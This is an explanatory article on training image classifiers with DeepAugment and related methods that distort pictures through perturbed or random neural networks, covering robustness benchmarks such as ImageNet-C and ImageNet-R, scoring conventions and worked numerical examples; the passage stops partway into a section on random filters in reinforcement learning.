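# DeepAugment and adversarial image-to-image augmentation: training image classifiers on pictures distorted by perturbed neural networks

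## What the technique is and the tests it is judged by

DeepAugment is a method for training image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures labels such as "goldfish" or "school bus". It makes extra training pictures with a second neural network, one that normally cleans, compresses or enlarges photographs. Changing the numbers inside this second network distorts its output, shifting colours, smearing detail and adding odd textures. The object usually stays recognisable, so the distorted picture can keep the original's label and join the training set. The added pictures are meant to help the classifier handle images unlike those in its original training set.

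Two papers founded this line of work. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020; final version at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), 2021) introduced DeepAugment, which disturbs the second network at random. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 2022) introduced AdversarialAugment, or AdA, which searches for the disturbance that most raises the classifier's error.

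### Where ordinary classifiers fail

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on it does well on new photographs of the same kind but badly on many other kinds of image. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that modern classifiers have an error rate of 22% on the usual ImageNet test images and 64% on the same images after noise, blur, fog and similar damage. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 50 layers, mislabelled 7.9% of photographs from 200 classes and 63.9% of paintings, toys and other depictions of the same classes.

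A distribution shift is any difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on. Research on DeepAugment deals mainly with two kinds. A corruption is a degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that leaves the object recognisable. A rendition is a painting, sketch, toy, embroidery or other non-photographic depiction.

Training on far more images has not eliminated the problem. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined six general-purpose image networks from OpenAI's CLIP family, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and Meta's DINOv2 family, trained on 142 million images. These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use. Everyday edits such as JPEG compression and blur often changed those numbers substantially. Glass blur, which mimics looking through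 frosted glass, cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier built on these networks by 9.4%.

Training on specific distortions works poorly when nobody knows in advance which ones the classifier will meet. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained one network per distortion and then tested each network on the other distortions. Training on one distortion helped slightly with a few others and hurt with some. In the most striking case, networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts pixel values by random amounts, and vice versa. The AugMix paper cites a similar failure for blur, where training on some blurs did not prepare networks for different blurs or for different settings of the same one. Because networks tend to memorise the particular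 distortions they are trained on, researchers turned to more varied training images.

### Handcrafted distortions and AugMix

Data augmentation means altering training images while keeping their labels correct. The usual methods are mirror flips and random crops. A flipped photo of a dog, for example, can still be labelled "dog". More elaborate schemes rotate, shear or recolour the image, and a programmer has to write each operation by hand.

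AugMix is the handcrafted scheme that researchers most often pair with DeepAugment. It starts by building three chains, each consisting of one to three operations picked at random, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels, with a random strength wherever an operation has one. Each chain processes its own copy of the original image. AugMix then blends the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to one, and blends the outcome with the untouched original:

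$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

If the weights $w_i$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.4, the final picture is 40% original, and the three processed copies contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Mixing short chains of operations adds variety while keeping the picture close to the original. A single long chain would quickly make it unrecognisable.

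AugMix also makes two different mixtures of each original image and adds a training penalty when the classifier's predictions for the three pictures disagree. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far several probability distributions lie from their average and is zero when they all match.

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations similar to the changes in the standard tests. They removed the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, along with one that covers part of the image, and used no noise or blur. Otherwise, a good score might only show that the classifier had already trained on the test distortions.

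### Distortions from a disturbed network

An image-to-image network is a neural network that takes an image and returns an image. For example, an autoencoder compresses a picture into a compact code and rebuilds the picture from it, while a super-resolution network returns a larger, sharper version. Both consist of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, which training has fixed, then combines the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Only the activations change from one picture to the next.

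DeepAugment distorts an image by changing the weights or activations of an image-to-image network as the image passes through it. Changing some weights gives a slightly different network, while changing the activations alters the signal passed between layers. In either case, the network still mostly reproduces the content of its input, as it was trained to do, so a picture of a dog becomes a picture of a strange-looking dog. A single change deep in the network can affect the whole picture in ways that would be awkward to write as a handcrafted operation.

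A disturbed picture can safely keep its original label only if the disturbance is moderate. If the disturbance wipes out the picture, the classifier trains on a meaningless blur labeled "dog". If it is too weak, the copy is nearly identical to the original and adds little. Every method in this family therefore needs a way to control the strength of the disturbance, whether it chooses the disturbance at random or by a search.

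The search has its roots in adversarial training, a defence against tiny pixel changes that someone has picked to fool a classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner search looks for the pixel change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The change must stay within the set $\mathcal{S}$. An $\ell_\infty$ bound lets no pixel value change by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, while an $\ell_2$ bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.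 With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the setting that Hendrycks and colleagues used for comparison, a pixel value may change by at most four steps on a scale of 255. The search repeatedly takes small steps in a direction that raises the loss, and returns to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. Heavy fog or strong blur changes many pixels by far more than such a bound permits, so AdA applies the search to the weights of an image-to-image network instead of to the pixels.

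### The test sets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two standard tests for corruptions. The larger, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation photographs, producing 75 damaged versions of each. Software generates all the corruptions and varies them where possible, so every fog cloud, for instance, is unique. The last column below gives the average error of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used as the baseline for scores on this test.

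| Group | Corruptions | Where such damage arises | AlexNet's average error, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors | 88.6%, 89.4%, 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, moving cameras | 82.0%, 82.6%, 78.6%, 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight | 86.7%, 82.7%, 81.9%, 56.5% |
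| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, local warping, enlargement, compression | 85.3%, 64.6%, 71.8%, 60.7% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test's 15 corruptions, and to say so plainly if they do. Researchers may train on other distortions. They can tune their methods on four spare corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

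CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The public release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), has one file per corruption, each containing the 10,000 test images at every severity from 1 to 5. Experiments on it need relatively little computation, so it is popular for testing computationally demanding methods. However, a blur that only softens a large photograph can make a picture this small unrecognizable.

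ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* and holds 30,000 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes. The people who assembled the original ImageNet were told to accept only photographs, so renditions are unfamiliar to a classifier trained on it. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for candidates, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to filter them, and had graduate students check what remained. No formula turns a photograph into an embroidery, so this test cannot be reduced to a list of operations as ImageNet-C can. Its score is a plain percentage, which some papers give as error and others as accuracy.

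All three tests work only if the classifier has not been trained on similar images, and many current models have been. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C. They also cite evidence that test sets based on style overlap with the 400-million-image version of LAION. A model trained on such a collection may score well because its training data included blurred pictures and cartoons, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle new kinds of images. Li and colleagues therefore built a replacement test from six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics of unrelated small pictures. The older tests are still valid for classifiers trained only on ImageNet's photographs, like those in the two founding papers.

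### The mean corruption error

Results on ImageNet-C come as a mean corruption error, or mCE, where lower is better. For a corruption $c$, let $E_{s,c}$ be the classifier's error rate at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the sum over the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

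Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Suppose a test has only two corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness, and a hypothetical classifier's error, averaged over the five severities, is 70% on noise and 30% on brightness. AlexNet's averages are 88.6% and 56.5%, so the classifier's corruption errors are 70/88.6, or 79.0%, and 30/56.5, or 53.1%. The mCE is the mean of these two, about 66%, while the classifier's average error before the division is 50%.

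An mCE is a ratio, not an error rate, so it can exceed 100 when a classifier does worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this with SqueezeNet, a compact network that makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs. Its corruption error on JPEG compression was 134, meaning it got about 81% of the compressed images wrong, while AlexNet got 60.7% wrong. Its mCE over all 15 corruptions was 104.4.

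A classifier with a lower mCE also does not necessarily lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, much better than AlexNet, but its error rate on clean images was also much lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed the relative mCE, which compares only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, which shows that its better mCE came mostly from being a more accurate classifier in general.

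For CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually skip the division and average the error rates directly. Calian and colleagues call both figures mCE and state that only the ImageNet version is weighted by AlexNet. The invented classifier above would score 50 under one convention and 66 under the other for the same mistakes, and the two tests also differ in image size and number of classes. Comparing a CIFAR-10-C score of 12 with an ImageNet-C score of 60 therefore does not show which classifier is more robust. Comparing two ImageNet-C scores can also mislead if the set-ups differ. Calian and colleagues shrank their ImageNet pictures to 128 by 128 pixels to save computation, and their ResNet-50 with standard training scored 82.4, nearly six points worse than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested.

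## Distorting images with a perturbed pretrained network: DeepAugment

DeepAugment creates its distorted images before the classifier's training begins. It passes every training photograph through a perturbed image-to-image network and saves the output, then does the same with a second network. Hendrycks and colleagues train the classifier on the two distorted versions of ImageNet together with the clean original. Both image-to-image networks are pretrained models from earlier projects, so there is no need to train a new one.

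### The two distortion networks

One of the networks is EDSR, a super-resolution network. Lim, Son and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution*, partly by removing unnecessary modules from older designs. Chawda (2022) explains in *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for single-image super-resolution* that EDSR contains a series of residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input. EDSR has constant scaling layers where many networks have batch normalisation, and this keeps the range of values in the output similar to that in the input.

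DeepAugment's copy of EDSR has 1,369,859 parameters (weights, plus constants that the layers add to their results), according to Calian and colleagues, who reused the same trained networks for AdversarialAugment. This is exactly the number in an EDSR network with 16 residual blocks, 64 channels per layer and a final stage that doubles the picture's width and height. A channel is one of the parallel grids of numbers in which a layer holds its activations, like the separate red, green and blue grids of a colour photograph.

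The other network, CAE, is a compressive autoencoder with 2,241,859 parameters. Its encoder compresses the picture into a compact code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. This compression loses some information, so even an unperturbed CAE returns a slightly degraded copy.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their choice of these two networks arbitrary. They picked two different designs to show that the approach does not depend on one architecture.

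### One disturbed layer, as an illustration

A row of four pixels shows why a small change to a network's weights can change the look of a picture. The row has the invented values 10, 10, 50, 50, where higher numbers are brighter, so there is an edge in the middle. A residual layer slides the filter (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25) along the row and adds the result to the row. Beyond each end, it repeats the end pixel.

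At the second pixel, the filter gives −0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −10. At the third, it gives −0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.25 × 50 = +10. At both ends it gives zero, because all three pixels under the filter are equal. Adding these corrections to the original values produces 10, 0, 60, 50. This sharpens the edge by making its dark side darker and its bright side brighter.

Negating the three weights reverses the corrections, and the row becomes 10, 20, 40, 50. The edge is now a gradual slope, so the same layer blurs the picture. The table lists other perturbations of the layer.

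| Disturbance | Corrections | Resulting row | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, −10, +10, 0 | 10, 0, 60, 50 | Sharpens the edge |
| Negate the filter | 0, +10, −10, 0 | 10, 20, 40, 50 | Blurs the edge |
| Set the filter to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 50, 50 | Leaves the row unsharpened |
| Double the filter | 0, −20, +20, 0 | 10, −10, 70, 50 | Oversharpens; −10 becomes black |
| Negate only the third correction | 0, −10, −10, 0 | 10, 0, 40, 50 | Darkens both sides of the edge |
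| Remove negative corrections | 0, 0, +10, 0 | 10, 10, 60, 50 | Brightens one side only |

The first three disturbances change the weights, and the last two change the activations. The dark half and the bright half remain in every case, because the layer only adds something to the row it received. This helps explain why a picture can pass through a damaged residual network and still show its subject.

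Some layers in a real network are more sensitive to disturbance because they have no bypass for the original signal. In EDSR, these include the first layer, which turns colours into 64 channels, and the last, which turns channels back into colours. CAE passes the whole image through a compact code, so damage there affects the decoder's output. Disturbances also compound, since each later layer works on the altered output of the one before. It is therefore hard to predict the final picture from the name of an operation.

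### Operations on the weights

To make a perturbed network, the program loads the clean weights, picks a random subset from a list of hand-written operations, and applies them one after another. Hendrycks and colleagues name zeroing, negating, convolving, transposing and applying activation functions. Calian and colleagues, describing the same lists, also name scaling.

The weights of these networks mostly sit in filters, small grids that slide over the picture like the three-number filter above. The main operations change them as follows:

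- Negating reverses the sign of the weights, so a filter that brightened a spot darkens it.
- Zeroing removes the contribution of the weights it touches.
- Transposing swaps a filter's rows and columns. A filter that responded to vertical edges then responds to horizontal ones.
- Scaling strengthens or weakens a filter's effect.
- Convolving slides a small random filter over the network's own filters and replaces each weight with a mixture of its neighbours.

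Calian and colleagues count 9 operations for CAE and 17 for EDSR. If any combination is allowed, CAE has 512 possible subsets and EDSR has 131,072. Some operations also use random numbers, such as the values in a small convolution filter, so the same subset can give different results each time.

The program starts from the clean weights at every draw. Otherwise, each perturbation would add to the previous ones, and after a few thousand draws the network's output would probably be unrecognisable.

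People have to write the operations separately for each network. An operation that suits a residual block in EDSR may be useless or destructive in CAE's decoder, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the choice of layers may vary with the architecture. Calian and colleagues see this as a weakness, because adding a third network means studying its internals and writing a new list of operations. Their own method needs only a limit on how much the weights change.

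Hendrycks and colleagues say that they did not choose the operations carefully, and they take the results as evidence that mixing many different operations works without tuning. This is a reasonable inference about the mixture as a whole, but it does not show which operations matter. Their ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to measure its contribution, compare EDSR alone with CAE alone and do not test individual operations, so some of the 26 may do nothing useful.

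### Operations on the activations

The program also changes the signal as a picture passes through the network. It picks a random subset of operations from another list and applies each at a different layer. The pseudocode from Hendrycks and colleagues lists three of them: flipping the signal, negating it under a random mask, and applying GELU. GELU is an activation function, a formula applied to each activation separately. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative values to nearly zero, as in the last row of the table.

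*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of DeepAugment's developers, gives a version of the list that also includes dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Calian and colleagues describe two further kinds of operation. One reorders the activations along a random dimension, so that, for example, the next layer receives one channel's pattern in place of another's. The other multiplies the activations by a random matrix. Its entries may be ones and zeros, which switch off parts of the signal, or plus and minus ones with equal probability (a Rademacher matrix), which reverse about half of the signs.

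Changes to the activations can vary across a picture. Negating a filter blurs every edge the filter responds to, whereas a random mask on the activations can reverse the network's correction in one spot and leave it unchanged in the next.

### The whole procedure

In plain language, the pseudocode comes to this:

```
load the clean weights and disturb them at random
for each training image:
    with probability 0.05:
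        reload the clean weights and disturb them anew
    draw new operations for the activations
    pass the image through the network, applying
        the operations at different layers
    save the result with the original's label
```

The program runs this loop once with EDSR and once with CAE. At each image, there is a 5% chance of getting a new set of perturbed weights, so each set is used for 1/0.05 = 20 images on average. About half of the sets are used for 14 images or fewer, and about one in twenty is used for more than 58. According to a comment in the pseudocode, the 5% is arbitrary.

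Across ImageNet's training set, each network gets roughly 64,000 different sets of perturbed weights. Images processed with the same weights are still distorted differently, because the program draws new activation operations for every image. The distortion also depends on the image, so a perturbed sharpening filter can change a zebra a great deal while having no effect on a clear sky.

The order in which the images are distorted can matter. Image collections often keep each class in its own folder, and a program that reads the folders in turn will apply one set of weights to about 20 neighbouring pictures of the same class. ImageNet has about 1,281 training photographs per class, so each class gets about 64 sets of its own. If one set produces an unusual green cast, that cast might appear only on goldfish, and the classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of a goldfish. Shuffling the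 images before distorting them removes this risk. To check an existing collection, one can lay out copies from one class in the order the program made them, next to a similar sheet from another class, and look for casts or textures that only one class has.

The pseudocode abbreviates its lists of operations and omits their strengths, such as the range of a scaling factor. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to the released code for these details. The code is in the repository *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment* (Hendrycks, 2020) under the permissive MIT licence, and the listing shows it was last changed in July 2021. The repository also links to the trained weights of three classifiers: a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and a larger ResNeXt-101 trained with both. Someone who only needs a robust ImageNet classifier can download one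 of these and skip the distortion step.

### Why DeepAugment makes the copies in advance

Most augmentations, including flips and crops, run during training and change a photograph differently each time the classifier processes it. DeepAugment's original version runs offline, creating and storing all the distorted copies before training starts.

Classifiers train on batches, often of several hundred pictures, and graphics processors are fast because they apply the same weights to a whole batch at once. If a batch went through a disturbed EDSR together, every picture in it would get the same weights and activation operations. Each update of the classifier would then rest on a single kind of distortion, perhaps a blur in one step and a colour shift in the next. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted more variety, so they fed the pictures through one at a time. This would have slowed training if done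 along the way, so they did it beforehand, which required only one pass per picture and network, plus storage.

Working offline also lets people look at the pictures before training on them. The same copies can train any number of classifiers, which makes comparisons between them fairer, and other researchers can download the copies without running EDSR or CAE. People have long shared *ImageNet-C*-style test sets as files in the same way. In March 2026, someone published *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* (2026), a 31.0-gigabyte archive of ImageNet pictures preprocessed for DeepAugment. Anyone who trains on such an archive also inherits its random draws, including any bad ones.

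Hendrycks and colleagues later gave each picture in a batch its own distortion during training by using small untrained networks instead of EDSR and CAE.

### Training on the clean and distorted pictures

The clean set and two distorted copies give the classifier 3 × 1,281,167 = 3,843,501 training pictures. If the program samples all three versions equally, two thirds of the pictures it draws are distorted. The classifier and its loss don't have to change.

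The clean third is important because the classifier will still be used on ordinary photographs. It also limits the harm from bad copies. If a perturbed network ruins one version of a photograph, the classifier can still learn what the object looks like from the clean version and, usually, from the other network's version.

Calian and colleagues, who trained their own DeepAugment classifiers for comparison, describe a program that first draws pictures at random from the clean or the distorted set, then applies the usual random crops and flips. If AugMix is also used, it comes last, so a single picture can carry both a network's distortion and a mixture of handcrafted ones.

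They trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, with 4,096 pictures in each batch. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose during five warm-up epochs and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. They multiplied its nominal starting value of 0.1 by the batch size over 256, giving 1.6. For CIFAR-10 they used 300 epochs, batches of 1,024 and, by the same rule, a rate of 0.4. They used the same schedule for every method they compared, so differences between their classifiers do not come from training length. Because the schedule is their own, their scores may not match those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

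### Checking the distorted copies

Hendrycks and colleagues say that DeepAugment's pictures preserve their meaning, and they show examples in which the subject is easy to recognise, but a few examples cannot establish how often the method fails. The procedure does not compare the output with the original, so a picture of a goldfish that has been distorted beyond recognition still goes into the training set with the label "goldfish".

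The simplest way to check for unrecognisable pictures is to view a random sample. If a person looks at 300 copies and can recognise the subject in all of them, the true share of ruined copies is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). On ImageNet, 1% would still be about 12,800 pictures per network, though a classifier can usually tolerate that many bad examples among nearly four million. When a ruined copy turns up, it also helps to check the copies made just before and after it, because a fault in the weights will have affected every picture that shared them. If only one picture is bad, the cause is more likely an activation operation.

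When Calian and colleagues searched for perturbations of CAE's weights, they found that CAE helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. They suspect that CAE removes too much fine detail from such small images. Operations that work on ImageNet may therefore be too strong for smaller images and need to be checked separately on them.

A distorted copy can be clear and still have the wrong label, because some classes differ mainly in colour or fine detail. ImageNet has separate classes for lemons and oranges, and a shift towards red can make a lemon look like an orange. It also separates Norwich terriers from Norfolk terriers, which Hendrycks and colleagues considered too hard for their workers to tell apart in artistic renditions. A smeared photograph may still show a small brown dog but hide the features that identify its breed.

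People checking for such cases should not see the original or its label first, because knowing the answer makes a distorted picture easier to recognise. They can choose between the true class and a few similar ones. They should do the same for clean photographs, because some of those are hard to classify too, and the difference between the two error rates measures the harm done by the distortion. A sample spread evenly over 1,000 classes would contain few pictures from classes that depend on colour or fine detail, such as lemons or terriers, so it makes sense to add more of them.

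Software can help choose which pictures to check. One option is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Calian and colleagues use it in AdversarialAugment to pull a picture back towards the original when the distortion is too severe. DeepAugment has no such safeguard. Another option is to run an ordinary classifier on the copies and flag those it gets wrong. Neither should be used to delete pictures automatically. A photographic negative gets a poor SSIM score although people can recognise it, and the pictures an ordinary classifier gets wrong include those most useful for training a new one.

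Each distortion network produces its own artefacts. AdversarialAugment perturbs the same two networks as DeepAugment, and Calian and colleagues saw that EDSR kept fine detail in its pictures while CAE lost it. Both shifted colours. CAE also produced a grid-like pattern, which they attribute to the transposed convolutions in its decoder. These layers enlarge the compact code by placing a small patch on a larger grid for each number in the code, and the edges of the patches can be visible.

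A grid that appears equally in every class carries no information about the label, so memorising it does not help the classifier. But training only on CAE's copies reduces variety, because many of them have grids and soft detail and few have distortions that leave fine detail intact. Using two networks reduces this problem, and in the ablations the pair did better than either network alone.

A grid is often visible when a few copies are enlarged. Fainter patterns show up in the difference between each copy and its original. One can measure the strength of each spatial frequency in these differences, meaning how quickly brightness changes across the picture, and average the results over a few hundred images. A repeating grid produces sharp peaks at fixed frequencies, while the varied content of the photographs is spread over many frequencies. Running the test separately for EDSR and CAE shows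 which network is responsible.

Neither network is well suited to transforming the whole picture, such as by rotating or shifting it, a limitation that Calian and colleagues attribute to most image-to-image networks. It is therefore normal for every object in the distorted copies to stay upright and in place. Basart reports that the developers did not try networks built for geometric transformations, but notes that DeepAugment combines well with AugMix, which does rotate and shear pictures.

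The stored copies stay the same in every epoch, so in 90 passes over the combined set, the classifier sees the same EDSR version of a given photograph 90 times. Random crops and flips change the framing but not the colour cast or the smearing. AugMix adds some new variation. With enough repetition, the classifier may memorise individual copies and gain less tolerance for distortions in general.

A simple experiment will show whether the classifier has memorised the stored distorted copies. One makes new distorted copies of a few thousand training photographs, using fresh random draws, and compares the classifier's error on these with its error on the stored copies of the same photographs. Both groups have the same objects and kinds of distortion, so a much lower error on the stored copies suggests memorisation. Storing several versions of each photograph or replacing the copies partway through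 training would then help, but would take more disk space or more computation.

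## Distorting images with untrained random networks

DeepAugment perturbs EDSR and CAE, two networks already trained to reproduce photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested an untrained distortion network with random weights. It runs while the classifier trains, so a photograph gets a new distortion each time it is used, with no need to store copies or write a list of operations. Other researchers have simplified the idea to a single random filter.

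### Noise2Net

The untrained network, Noise2Net, is a chain of four residual blocks. Each block computes

$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon\, f_{\Theta}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the picture entering the block, $f_\Theta$ is a small stack of convolutions with random weights $\Theta$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the distortion. The stack follows Res2Net, which combines filters covering small and large areas. Each block adds its distortion to its input, so the picture's content mostly survives even without training.

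For each batch, the program draws one random value of $\varepsilon$ between 0.375 and 0.75 for all four blocks. If $f_\Theta$ returned a signal as strong as its input but unrelated to it, each block would multiply the variance of the pixel values by $1+\varepsilon^2$. After four blocks, the original picture would account for roughly 59% of the variance at $\varepsilon = 0.375$ and 17% at $\varepsilon = 0.75$. In practice, the added signal is a filtered version of the picture, so it carries many of the same outlines.

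The program also draws new weights for every batch and new kernel sizes and dilations once per epoch. The kernel size is the number of pixels a filter reads across its width, and the dilation is the spacing between those pixels, so a filter with a kernel size of 3 and a dilation of 2 spans five pixels.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each picture in a batch its own distortion with grouped convolution, which divides a layer's input channels into groups and applies separate filters to each.

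For example, the program stacks a batch of three RGB pictures into a single input with nine channels and runs a convolution with three groups. The table shows what happens to one pixel that has the same colour in all three pictures (red 100, green 50 and blue 20). The filters are one pixel wide, and their weights are invented.

| Picture | Channels in the stack | Weights for red, green, blue | New red value |
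|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 | 50 − 10 + 20 = 60 |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | −0.4, 1.2, 0.5 | −40 + 60 + 10 = 30 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 | 0.9, 0.6, −0.5 | 90 + 30 − 10 = 110 |

Each picture has two more sets of weights for its new green and blue values. The program then splits the nine output channels back into three pictures. This takes one pass, and no picture affects another. A batch of 256 pictures works the same way, with 768 channels and 256 groups. The pictures in a batch still share the same $\varepsilon$, kernel sizes and dilations.

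### Does the distortion network need training?

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each kind of distortion and tested it on ImageNet-R. The gap in the last column is the error on renditions minus the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Distortion network | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| EDSR | 7.9% | 60.3% | 52.4 |
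| CAE | 7.6% | 58.5% | 50.9 |
| EDSR and CAE | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| Noise2Net | 7.2% | 57.6% | 50.4 |
| All three | 7.4% | 56.0% | 48.6 |

The paper prints a gap of 55.1 for EDSR, but the error rates it reports give 52.4 (60.3 minus 7.9). The other printed gaps are correct.

Noise2Net beat the EDSR and CAE pair by 0.2 points, or about 60 of the 30,000 renditions. This lead is too small to show that Noise2Net is better, but the untrained network did about as well as the two trained ones. A distortion network therefore does not need training to improve a classifier's accuracy on renditions.

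It is hard to tell whether training the distorting networks helps at all, because Noise2Net produced new distortions throughout the classifier's training, while EDSR and CAE supplied fixed copies. The new distortions may have made up for each one being less useful. Storing a single set of Noise2Net copies, or perturbing EDSR again in every epoch, would separate the two effects, but Hendrycks and colleagues report neither experiment. With all three networks, the error was 1.6 points lower than with Noise2Net alone. The trained networks may contribute distortions that random weights rarely produce, or the classifier may benefit from more variety.

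The Noise2Net results also cover only renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues report ImageNet-C scores for EDSR, CAE and the two combined, but not for Noise2Net, so its effect on robustness to noise, blur, weather and compression is unknown.

### A single random filter

The simplest random network is a single convolution. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2019) placed a random convolution in front of programs that learn to play games and control robots. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu et al., 2020) introduced RandConv, a version for image classifiers. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (Choi, Das et al., 2023) introduced Pro-RandConv, which replaces RandConv's larger filters with a small one applied repeatedly.

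| | Random input layer | RandConv | Pro-RandConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter width in pixels | 3 | 1, 3, 5 or 7, at random | 3 |
| Times applied | Once | Once | 1 to 10, with the same weights |
| Use of undistorted pictures | 10% of the time | Half the time, in the version without blending | Every picture, alongside its distorted copy |
| Blending with the original | No | In one version, in random proportions | No |
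| Consistency penalty | Yes, on internal features | Optional, on predictions | No |

A row of six pixels shows what such a filter does. Suppose the row is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, with an edge in the middle, and the random filter is (0.6, −0.9, 0.8). Unlike the residual layer in the earlier example, this layer replaces the row with the filter's output. In the dark half, away from the edge, the result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 5. In the bright half it is 25. The two pixels next to the edge become 37 and 1, giving 5, 5, 37, 1, 25, 25. The brightness has changed and an odd fringe has appeared, but the boundary between the two areas is in the same place.

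The filter changes fine texture much more than large areas. If the row alternates between 10 and 50, the same filter turns each 10 into 61 and each 50 into −31. The darker stripes become the brighter ones, and the difference between them grows from 40 to 92, while the difference between the two large areas shrank from 40 to 20.

A filter one pixel wide only mixes the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so it recolours the picture without blurring or sharpening it. A wider filter, $k$ pixels across, overlaps a straight edge at $k-1$ positions, so it produces a fringe $k-1$ pixels wide. For a width of 7, the fringe is six pixels wide, which is less than 3% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but almost a fifth of the width of a 32-pixel picture, where it can hide the stroke of a digit.

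Xu and colleagues back up this intuition with a theorem. They treat the small patch of pixels around each location as a list of numbers $p$, and the random filter as a matrix $U$ that turns the list into a new colour. For two patches, the ratio

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\lVert U p_i - U p_j\rVert}{\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert}$$

measures how much the filter stretches or shrinks the difference between them. If $r_{ij}$ were the same for all pairs, similar patches would stay similar and different ones would stay different. For 1,000 patches and weights with a standard deviation of 1, the theorem guarantees only that the ratios probably lie between 0.01 and 5.8. On real pictures, Xu and colleagues found that 80% of the ratios were between 0.56 and 2.87. This is a fivefold range, so the filter preserves shapes only approximately, and an unlucky draw can give an object nearly the same colour as its background.

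### Random filters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Agents that learn from images often fail when only the scenery changes. Lee and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They trained agents on one level and then tested them on the same level with new backgrounds. The ordinary agent succeeded 100% of the time with the original background and 34.6% of the time with the new ones.

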